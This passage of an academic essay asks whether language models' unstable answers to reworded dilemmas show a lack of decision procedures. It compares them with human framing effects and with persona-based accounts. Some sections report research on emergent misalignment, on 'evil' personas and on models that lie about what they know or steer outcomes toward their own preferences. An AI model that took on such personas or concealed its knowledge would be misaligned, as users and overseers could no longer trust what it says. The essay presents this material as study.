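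The sampler ran at temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, sampling probably accounts for no more than the 11% of answers that changed when Oh and Demberg added double bars, well below the 37% that changed when they exchanged the labels. But the model gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6% of dilemmas, while random guessing would do so in only about 0.003%, so its choices were somewhat consistent. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

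Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. In a control where one option killed people and the other spared them, the models were accurate across the different prompts. So the models could follow the task, and labels and positions mattered most when neither option was plainly better. The experiment is good evidence that these four models, all from 2023 and 2024, had no stable answer to most of the dilemmas, but it gives little support to the idea that they were reproducing human opinion. Oh and Demberg also did not put the relabelled dilemmas to people, so the experiment has no human baseline for the edits.

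Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in surveys of cultural values. They put opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature 0, then reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number or letter. On a scale from 0 to 1, these edits often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Such an edit could therefore make a model appear to share a different country's values. But the study did not measure how far people's answers move under the same edits, so it cannot show that models are less stable than people.

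In a second set of tests, the models rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects. Asking for reasons had much larger effects. On letters that differed in indulgence and restraint, it shifted ratings from clustering at 1 to favoring 4. Average ratings for long-term orientation ranged from 3.74 to 2.92 depending on whether the prompt asked for the view of a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

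The change of role is more than a surface change, although Khan and colleagues call it trivial. A job applicant and a hiring manager may reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that predicts human text should reflect that difference. Asking for reasons also changes more than the presentation, because the model then writes more text, which can affect its answer. The reversed scales are better evidence that a model has no stable answer.

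Khan and colleagues also tested imitation more directly by asking models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With a prompt taken from earlier work, the models' answers for different countries were on average 6.1 times as far apart as the human answers. When they optimized the prompt using examples of human answers, the ratio fell to 1.9. The human answers clustered together, and the models' answers were outside that cluster. A model that faithfully reproduced what people in each country say would have given answers closer to the human ones.

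### The claim that models hold coherent values

The best-known evidence against the sceptics comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Utility Engineering* whether models are "merely parroting opinions". They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". For most experiments they sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they presented each pair in both orders.

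They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility is not one number but a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in about 84% of samples. When these predictions fit the choices well, including choices left out of the fitting, a single ranking can account for what the model prefers.

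Models' choices fit a utility function more closely as the models grew more capable. Cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. On open questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different quantities of each good and calculated what quantities of different goods had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

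"Utility Engineering" tested whether the utilities inferred from models' choices stayed stable when the prompt changed. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings correlated highly across seven languages, different option labels, typos and several phrasings of the question. The paper's "framing" test reworded the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?", while keeping the descriptions of the outcomes the same. The tests therefore show robustness to surface changes, but none resembles the switch from lives saved to lives lost. A high correlation over many outcomes can also hide reversals between outcomes of similar value.

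Some models always chose "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and found that utilities fitted better when the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. A sceptic could say that the models had no answer and fell back on a letter, which predicts the same choices for those pairs.

Coherent utilities are evidence against the claim that models have no stable answers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models reproduce human writing. That writing generally treats saving a child as better than receiving a parrot, so a model that reproduced it would also rank many outcomes coherently. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that capable models have similar utilities because they learned from overlapping data.

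Khan and colleagues retested the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When they gave the model a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. They infer that the earlier ranking came mostly from forcing a choice. This is a good reason to doubt the finding, but choosing "no preference" every time is also a very stable answer. The retest also doesn't show how the model would choose between one Japanese life and ten American ones, where someone who valued all lives equally would save the ten.

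Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, instead made the outcomes better or worse. They turned 100 outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should prefer a better version at least as much. A ladder passes only if the share of choices favouring the outcome never falls as the versions improve.

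| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test bears more closely on dispositions than a label swap does, because each step changes facts that a chooser should care about. The largest model did worse than the middle one, which is evidence against the claim that models become more coherent with scale. The pass mark is strict in that a single small dip fails a whole comparison, though a model that rejected all seven versions would pass. Still, Ajavi and colleagues found too many failures for a fixed ranking of outcomes to explain the choices, particularly when the models answered without reasoning. The failures don't show which human texts, if any, the models were following.

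Even a stable ranking may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated each model's utilities, then gave it pairs of tasks that differed only in whether success would bring about an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which found that the work was no better when the model preferred the outcome. The rankings may therefore describe how a model answers questions about outcomes, but not what it works towards.

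### Changes that call for a different text

The argument from training predicts most clearly that a model's choices will change when an edit changes the kind of text it is writing. Trhlik and colleagues tested such edits on five models in over 1.2 million pairwise choices. For instance, a model chose which of two countries has "better vibes", either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The setting changed the results far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. When they repeated the test with 50 of the outcomes used to measure utilities, the broad order held, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

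All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in video scripts, relative to their own averages, and countries of the Global North higher when given no context. Trhlik and colleagues call these shifts "structured, not stochastic". The pattern is consistent with models having learned what different kinds of text usually contain, and it counts against the claim that they answer at random. Showing that the models were reproducing such texts would still require comparing their choices with those in real scripts and Reddit posts.

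Sensitivity to context also seemed to grow with capability. Country rankings differed significantly between settings in 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, the largest model was the least sensitive to trivial edits overall. A better predictor of human text should show both trends, since it would ignore labels and respond to genre. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because it comes from so few models.

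The survival vote of Wang and Zhang, in which models mostly chose A under the first wording and B under the second, is harder to interpret. Neither wording gives the full rules, and the gaps are in different places:

| Your choice and the majority's | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | You survive | You survive |
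| You choose B, most choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B, most choose B | Not stated | You survive |

Wang and Zhang assume that both unstated outcomes are survival, and most readers probably would too. Taken literally, though, the first wording gives no reason to choose B, because it includes only a risk of death. In the second, everyone survives if B wins. A system with a sound decision procedure could therefore choose A in the first and B in the second. The experiment would test framing better if both versions stated all four outcomes.

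The results do show that a model's answers can depend completely on which outcomes a prompt mentions. The 14 Claude models chose A in all 210 valid answers to the first wording and B in all 200 valid answers to the second. If the two prompts pose the same problem, this supports the claim that the models had no stable answer to it. It doesn't show that they were reproducing text, because Wang and Zhang did not examine what people write about such votes. They also did not test the wordings on people, who might have switched too.

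The change in wording had much less effect on responses with visible reasoning. Under the second wording, models chose B in 25.4% of these responses, compared with 81.1% of responses without visible reasoning. The two groups may have come from different models, so reasoning may not explain the difference. If it does, some of the switch came from models answering before they had worked out that choosing A was safe.

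## The case that human reversals block this inference

The sceptic's argument needs the premise that a system with a decision procedure would not change its choices when only the wording of a problem changes. The human-comparison objection offers people as a counterexample:

1. People often change their choices when someone rewords a problem and leaves its facts alone.
2. People have decision procedures.
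3. Therefore a system can have a decision procedure and still change its choices with the wording.
4. Therefore a model's changing choices do not, by themselves, show that it lacks a decision procedure.

The argument is valid, and decades of experiments support its first premise. The human effects can be as large as those in models. The gap between the two framings in the original disease experiment is within the range that Chandramouli and Gernand found when they gave six models a similar problem.

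A sceptic could reject the second premise and say that people have no decision procedures either. Grether and Plott's worry about optimization comes close to this, but a person can have a decision procedure without optimizing. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) quotes David Krantz, who thought people may have nothing to maximize because their goals are too different to compare on one scale. Krantz described people as problem solvers instead, and a method for solving problems is still a procedure even if it maximizes nothing.

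Psychologists and philosophers have several reasons for crediting people with decision procedures even though people's choices can reverse when a problem is reworded. Some of these reasons apply more easily to language models than others.

### Reversals that follow a rule

Psychologists can predict the pattern of people's preference reversals, which makes it easier to credit people with a method than if their answers changed for no discernible reason. Slovic explains people's high prices for high-payoff bets partly by compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so the size of a dollar prize matters more when people price bets than when they choose between them.

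This explanation implies that reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The explanation also implies that people will reverse their preferences even without a gamble. In another experiment, participants considered receiving $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

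Most people who reverse their preferences are consistent as long as the method of asking stays the same. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman showed this by adding a sum of cash that fell between the prices a person had given to two bets. They then looked at the person's choices between each pair of the three options. These choices were circular in only 10% of reversals. In the rest, they formed a consistent ranking that disagreed with the prices, most often because the person had overpriced the high-payoff bet.

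A regular pattern of choices does not distinguish a decision procedure from imitation, because a model that guesses what kind of author wrote a prompt is also following a rule. The rules that psychologists propose for people are decision procedures because they respond to payoffs and probabilities as well as wording. Prospect theory, for example, predicts that people will reject the sure programme under either wording if it saves too few lives. A model could follow a similar rule and still reverse its choices when the wording changes. But if its answers depended on option labels and ignored the payoffs, the comparison with people would give little reason to think it has a decision procedure.

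### Preferences that people form when asked

Slovic begins with a story about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's remark often fits preferences. When a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people construct their answer from whatever features and reasons the question brings to mind, rather than reading it off a "master list".

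One of Slovic's examples is a choice between two highway safety programmes. The first would save more lives, but at a higher cost per life. When researchers asked people to choose, 67% preferred the first. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who said the first programme would need to cost less than its actual $55 million, for instance, implicitly preferred the second. Only 4% of the preferences inferred this way favoured the first programme. Slovic's explanation is that people asked to choose look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

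Preferences formed in this way may not last. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. Simon suggests that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without limiting what they can choose later.

These findings weaken the inference from having no stored answer to having no procedure for reaching one. In Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, the chatbot had not settled on an object before the user asked for one. Many people likewise have not settled on a price for a bet before a psychologist asks, but they still have a way of arriving at one.

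However, the comparison with humans supports attributing decision procedures to models more than it supports attributing dispositions to them. Someone who favours one highway programme when choosing and the other when filling in a number has a method for answering both questions, but may have no disposition to favour either programme. The same could be true of a model.

### Wording that carries information

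People may also have good reason to respond to a change in wording. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) points out that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. It calls descriptions "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Leong (2017) gives the example of a cup that is half full of water. Speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it started full, so the phrase is a clue that it was full before. Similarly, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that calling minced beef "75% lean" can imply that minced beef is usually less lean.

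Leong tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect on their own. One group read about a basketball player's record, described as either shots made or shots missed, and estimated how well players usually shoot. People who read about shots made gave lower estimates. A second group saw these estimates alongside a neutral description of the player, and rated the player more highly when the estimates came from people who had read about shots made. The inferences were therefore enough to reproduce the usual effect, in which people judge something more favourably when it is described positively.

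In later work, Leong (2018) found that listeners stopped drawing different inferences from the two frames when the speaker's interests conflicted with theirs. This makes sense if listeners treat a speaker's wording as evidence and discount it when the speaker has a motive to mislead them. It is hard to explain as a simple reaction to pleasant and unpleasant words, because the frames still used those words.

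A similar explanation of the disease problem has less support. The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme might then save more than 200 people under the first wording and fewer than 200 under the second, so people could reasonably prefer it only under the first. In one of his experiments, 58% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. Adding "exactly" before the numbers changed these figures to 59% and 43%, which halved the gap. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

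Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and reported the results in *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada. They found a strong framing effect even when the text included "exactly". A colleague who runs a classroom version with "exactly" every year had found a gap of 63% to 25% among 250 students. Mandel published a reply, and in another experiment he found the framing effect only among people who read the number as a minimum. His explanation may be right for some people, but the effect does not seem to depend on it.

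A model trained on human writing could learn what a speaker's choice of words usually implies. If it rated the basketball player more highly after reading about shots made, the change might be as reasonable as a person's. This defence applies to reframings but not to most surface changes. Replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" adds no information about who will die in a car crash, so the model has no reason to change its answer.

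### Choices that a person's values leave open

Even when the wording carries no information, a person can give different answers without making an error. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that the usual objection to framing effects assumes people have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or values both exactly equally. They see no good reason why rational people should have such precise values.

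Suppose someone compares options on two scores, and thinks a point on the first is worth somewhere between two and three points on the second. They should prefer an option with scores of 5 and 5 to one with scores of 4 and 6, because the second option gives up a point on the first score to gain only one on the second. But if the second option instead has scores of 4 and 7.5, the gain is 2.5 points, and their values do not settle which option is better. They could then choose differently under two wordings without either choice conflicting with their values.

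This differs from valuing both options equally. If the options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better, but raising 7.5 to 7.6 would not settle the choice here. Even someone with complete preferences may have no single right answer to the disease problem, since a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors can choose either programme under either wording.

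The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that people can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions even when they know that both describe the same thing. He discusses the Greek king Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to get a wind for his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships, and prefers failing his ships to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following the goddess's will means murdering his daughter.

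Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences about an outcome with preferences about its aspects. Agamemnon might like one aspect of the sacrifice and hate another without giving the sacrifice itself two different rankings. Bermúdez's argument also offers little help with most experiments on models, because his examples involve someone who has both descriptions in mind and cannot reconcile them, while a model usually answers each wording in a separate conversation. McKenzie and colleagues note that he does not use this argument to explain simple framing effects on risky choices.

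### Attributing beliefs and desires to a whole pattern

Interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also gives a philosophical reason why a few reversals need not count against a person. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, for example, we might infer that she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain.

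Interpretationists look for the best explanation of someone's behaviour as a whole, so they can accept some inconsistency if the explanation works well elsewhere. A student who switches programmes in the disease problem would presumably still choose to save 600 people for certain over saving 200. Someone who assumes that the student wants to save lives will predict that choice and many others correctly, and will be wrong mainly when the options are close.

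The objection therefore helps a model only if beliefs and desires explain enough of the rest of its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but consider it an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act. As evidence that they do, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which models played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 made more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign that models can use game theory, but a sceptic could count it as instability, because earlier text changed a later choice.

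Coding agents provide better evidence. With tools such as code editors, these models can divide a large task into steps, write and test code, and change their plan when something fails. This behavior can naturally be explained by a desire to complete the task and beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein point out, however, that the user supplies the goal and that each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's argument that training models to behave well produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

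They call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess in one conversation need not care about the poem another agent is writing elsewhere. This is plausible for long tasks, where an agent does enough for someone to work out its goals. It is less convincing when a model answers one question with one letter, which reveals very little about an agent's goals. It would also mean that no agent ever reversed a choice between conversations, so such reversals could no longer count as evidence for or against anything.

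The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the different answers. The model's answers would then vary with what it expects the user to want, even if its beliefs stayed the same. This could explain why a model answers differently when a prompt hints at the user's opinion, but not why it would change its answer when the options get new labels, since the labels don't indicate what would please the user.

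Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that having a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Instability across prompts is a problem on this view too, since a representation that does not guide behaviour consistently may not count as a belief. But researchers can examine a model's internal workings, so Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether models have beliefs on this view than on interpretationism.

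### What the objection leaves open

Human reversals are a counterexample to the claim that reversals are incompatible with having a decision procedure, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. They do not show that any model has such a procedure. A calculator with a broken display also gives unstable answers, but this similarity to people is not evidence that it makes decisions.

Reversals can also be evidence against a decision procedure without ruling one out. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with a procedure has a 40% chance of reversing on a problem, and a system without one has an 80% chance. An observer who starts at 50% confidence that a system has a procedure should drop to 33% after seeing a reversal. An observer who starts 99.9% sure that a person has one should drop only to 99.8%. The human experiments show that a system with a procedure has some chance of reversing.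 A reversal would be no evidence at all only if that chance were the same without a procedure, and the experiments do not show that.

So it matters what other grounds we have for crediting people with decision procedures. One is that people learn from the consequences of their choices. Slovic notes that preference reversals disappeared in repeated markets that harshly penalized inconsistency. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but it can learn from what is in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that answers a question about Marie Curie's nationality better after seeing the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. An experimenter could therefore penalize a model for inconsistency over repeated rounds in a single conversation. If its reversals disappeared, that would be some evidence of a decision procedure, though a good text predictor might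 also continue a pattern of corrections without having such a procedure.

People also act on their preferences when they have something to lose, as the gamblers in Las Vegas did. A chatbot answering a survey has nothing comparable at stake, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that models did no better work when success would bring about an outcome they ranked highly. Coding agents' actions do have consequences, but their goals come from the user. This is a reason to doubt that the agents have preferences of their own, but not to deny that they have a decision procedure, since a lawyer pursuing a client's goals still has to decide how to achieve them.

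The remaining reason to treat people differently from models is that people can correct themselves when they notice that their choices conflict, and Tversky and Kahneman thought that they generally want to. However, McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments on both sides has little effect on their views. Reflection therefore supports the distinction less than one might expect.

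A model that corrects itself after seeing both of its answers might only be going along with the user's complaint. An experimenter could check this by also complaining about consistent answers and seeing whether the model gives those up just as readily.

### When unstable human answers express no attitude

The comparison with people can also support the sceptic, because social scientists do not always credit people with an attitude when their answers are unstable. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion on the issue. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

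*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who rate language models' output for developers to use in post-training. It places their ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, with constructed preferences in between. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the person values. Constructed preferences carry some, but depend on what the person happened to consider. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what the person does.

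In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a person rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classified this second case as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

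The 57% figure is a share of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. When people in a second dataset rated requests with equivalent meanings, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other. The classification also depends heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether there is anything in the content to have a preference about, so unsurprisingly they classified every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. Still, it is hard to see what lasting opinion could lead someone to rate a greeting both 10 and 100.

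They accept that choices can vary even when a preference exists, so a person who chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. They are more doubtful when choices change with surface wording or the order of the options. Applied to models, this standard would count against many of the answers that Oh and Demberg collected, because swapping the two scenarios or their labels often changed the answer.

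It would not support the broader claim that models have no way of deciding anything. Converse's respondents lacked opinions on particular political issues, but that doesn't suggest they couldn't decide where to live or what to buy. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B may be disposed to save more lives and to save humans over pets, where it was most consistent, but have no disposition in the dilemmas where its answer depended on which option came first.

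## The case that choices belong to a persona the prompt selects

Sceptics say a language model has no disposition behind its changing answers, and defenders reply that it may have one anyway, but both usually treat the model as a single chooser. A third position is that a model can express many personas, each with fairly stable preferences, and the prompt selects among them. Opposite answers to the same problem may then come from two personas, each of which would answer consistently if the wording changed but the persona did not.

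### From simulators to persona selection

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace this position to the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues developed in their work on role play. On that view, the characters a model plays are so numerous and short-lived that their preferences seem hardly worth studying.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also describe language models as simulating characters, but they give post-training a larger role. They write for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their account, a model learns to simulate people during pretraining because predicting what someone will write often requires working out what they believe and want. Post-training then makes one character, the Assistant, the usual speaker and refines its traits. Each training example makes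 the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer in that example.

Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also leads it to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into a user's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the model learned to write much the same code but did not become broadly malicious. This fits the explanation, because writing insecure code on request does not suggest malice.

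Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts and makes sense as a character. They contrast it with a role, which is shallower. In one of their examples, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, and the Assistant persona is still there. A model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not refuse them, and another persona seems to have replaced the Assistant.

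With a theory of this kind, researchers could explain any changed answer by supposing that a new persona gave it, so they need a way to identify personas without relying on the answers they want to explain. Lu and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Beckmann and Butlin describe, used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had three models answer questions as each of 275 characters, such as a librarian, a ghost and a nomad, and averaged the activations for each character. Four directions in the activations accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, while it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from assistant-like characters to fantastical or deviant ones.

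Lu and colleagues then followed a conversation in which questions about a model's experience gradually led it to claim that it was conscious. Its activations moved away from the assistant end as the conversation went on. When the researchers kept them near that end, the claims disappeared, so the position of the activations helped to cause the behaviour.

Whether personas have clear boundaries is less certain. Beckmann and Butlin think a model tends to settle into a few separate regions and resists leaving them, but they call the evidence partial and name only three candidates: the Assistant, an "evil" persona, and Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious. If personas blend into one another, it will often be unclear whether a prompt has selected a new one or slightly altered the old one.

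### How selection changes an answer

The persona view gives the probability of a choice as

P(choice | prompt) = sum over personas of P(persona | prompt) × P(choice | persona, facts)

This resembles the sum over authors in the argument from training, except that each persona chooses based on the facts of the problem, not its wording. Post-training also gives the Assistant persona most of the probability under ordinary prompts.

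Suppose the Assistant takes one box in Newcomb's problem 80% of the time and some other persona does so 10% of the time. If a prompt has a 95% chance of selecting the Assistant, the model will take one box in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% of runs. If another prompt has only a 30% chance of selecting it, the figure is 31%. The model's answers differ between the two prompts even though each persona's preferences stay the same.

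People who hold the persona view therefore agree with sceptics that it may be a mistake to ask what the model itself prefers, but they think a stable tendency does lie behind its answers. They also disagree with the claim that a model has one disposition that the prompt sometimes obscures, because two personas can have opposite dispositions without either being the true one.

If this is right, an edit that leaves the persona alone should have little effect on preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made one such edit by telling Gemma-3-27B that it was a helpful assistant. Across 200 tasks, its preferences with this prompt correlated at 0.975 with its preferences when it had no character description.

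The label effects that Oh and Demberg found are harder to explain this way. Nothing about "(A)" suggests a different character from "Case 1", yet switching between these labels often reversed a model's decisions. Marks and colleagues attribute similar oddities to a model's failure to simulate the Assistant well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was true, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. They compare this to an actor following inconsistent stage directions. They may be right, but the persona view becomes hard to refute if we attribute sensible answers to the persona and the rest to poor simulation, so it is better to treat label effects as something the view does not explain.

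The view also makes a single answer harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually simulate Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. A user would see the same denial either way. Similarly, a model that takes one box or both depending on the wording could be expressing one persona that is sensitive to wording, or switching between two personas that are not.

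### Persona switches and framing effects

A persona switch differs from a human framing effect because it changes the values behind the choice. In the prospect theory account of the disease problem, the student's value function is the same under both wordings, and only the reference point changes.

By the earlier calculation, rewording the disease problem changes someone's choice only if they already value the two options almost equally. A persona switch can reverse even a strong preference. For example, the Assistant strongly prefers writing a story to helping with a fraud, but an evil persona may prefer helping with the fraud.

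If a prompt selects a persona, its effects should also spread further than those of framing in humans, because a new character should choose differently on many subjects. A student who gambles after reading about lives lost has no particular reason to choose different friends. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that researchers trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Training caused this change, not a prompt, but it shows how widely a shift of persona can affect behaviour.

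Most framing experiments do not mention a character, so a persona switch is not the obvious explanation for their results. A switch could still contribute, because a passage about people dying may suggest a different narrator from one about everyone surviving. Wang and Zhang's survival vote cannot show whether this happened, since they recorded only the models' answers.

### Lawyers, actors and what lies behind a role

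People also make opposite choices in different roles. A lawyer may ask for a long sentence when prosecuting one case and a short one when defending another. Her role explains the difference, so the opposite requests don't show that she has no way of deciding. A model that picks mathematics problems when prompted to act as a mathematician and avoids them when prompted to act as a slacker may be just as consistent within each role.

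The comparison works best for shallow roles, where whoever plays the role keeps their own values and adopts someone else's goals only up to a point. A lawyer pursues her client's goals but will not forge evidence, and the Assistant will speak as Voldemort but refuse to help with a crime.

The lawyer analogy works less well if the prompt replaces the Assistant altogether. A lawyer has preferences outside court, decides whether to take the case, and can say what she privately thinks of her client. When one persona replaces another, the values that might have limited the role change too. Asking the model for its private opinion does not solve this problem, because the answer will normally come from the Assistant, which is itself a persona.

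Whether anything in a model corresponds to the lawyer is an open question. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant.
- On the "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona serves some aim, such as keeping users engaged, even if no persona has that aim.
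- On the "operating system" view, the model has no goals, and any goals in its output belong to the characters.
- On the "actor" view, another human-like persona plays the Assistant, much as an actor plays Hamlet, and might distort the part for its own purposes.

The lawyer is a good comparison only if something like the actor view is true, because on the operating system view there are parts but no one who plays them.

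One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which a model only predicts text. They wrote a user message that assigned one of two tasks by coin toss. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which prefers the dice task, continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, the model generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it came from typically gave each result about a 50% chance.

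Claude was continuing the user's words here, so its preferences evidently affect more than what the Assistant says. In a LessWrong post, Dumas suggests that the Assistant steers the text towards outcomes it prefers. Marks and colleagues add that the model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or may have learned to predict that events will turn out as the Assistant prefers. But the effect has limits. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

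Beckmann and Butlin compare a complete change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a responsible and well-liked railway worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe. Most people would say that he survived with a new character. One could likewise say that a single chooser persists when the persona changes mid-conversation, particularly since the new persona can draw on everything the old one processed. But Gage also kept his body, and a model has nothing comparable, so Beckmann and Butlin think it is also reasonable to count two minds, one for each set of values. On that view, a reversal between personas is a disagreement between two choosers rather than a change of mind.

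### Finding preferences in a model's activations

A model's answers alone cannot show whether its personas have anything in common. Gilg and colleagues looked inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, whose weights are public, for preferences that each model's personas share. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. They gave each model pairs of tasks in random order and had it choose which to complete. They then used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task from these choices.

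Next, they recorded a model's activations just after it had read a single task. These activations form a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Gilg and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to tune the fitting, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. They call w the preference vector. Moving the activations in its direction raises the predicted utility.

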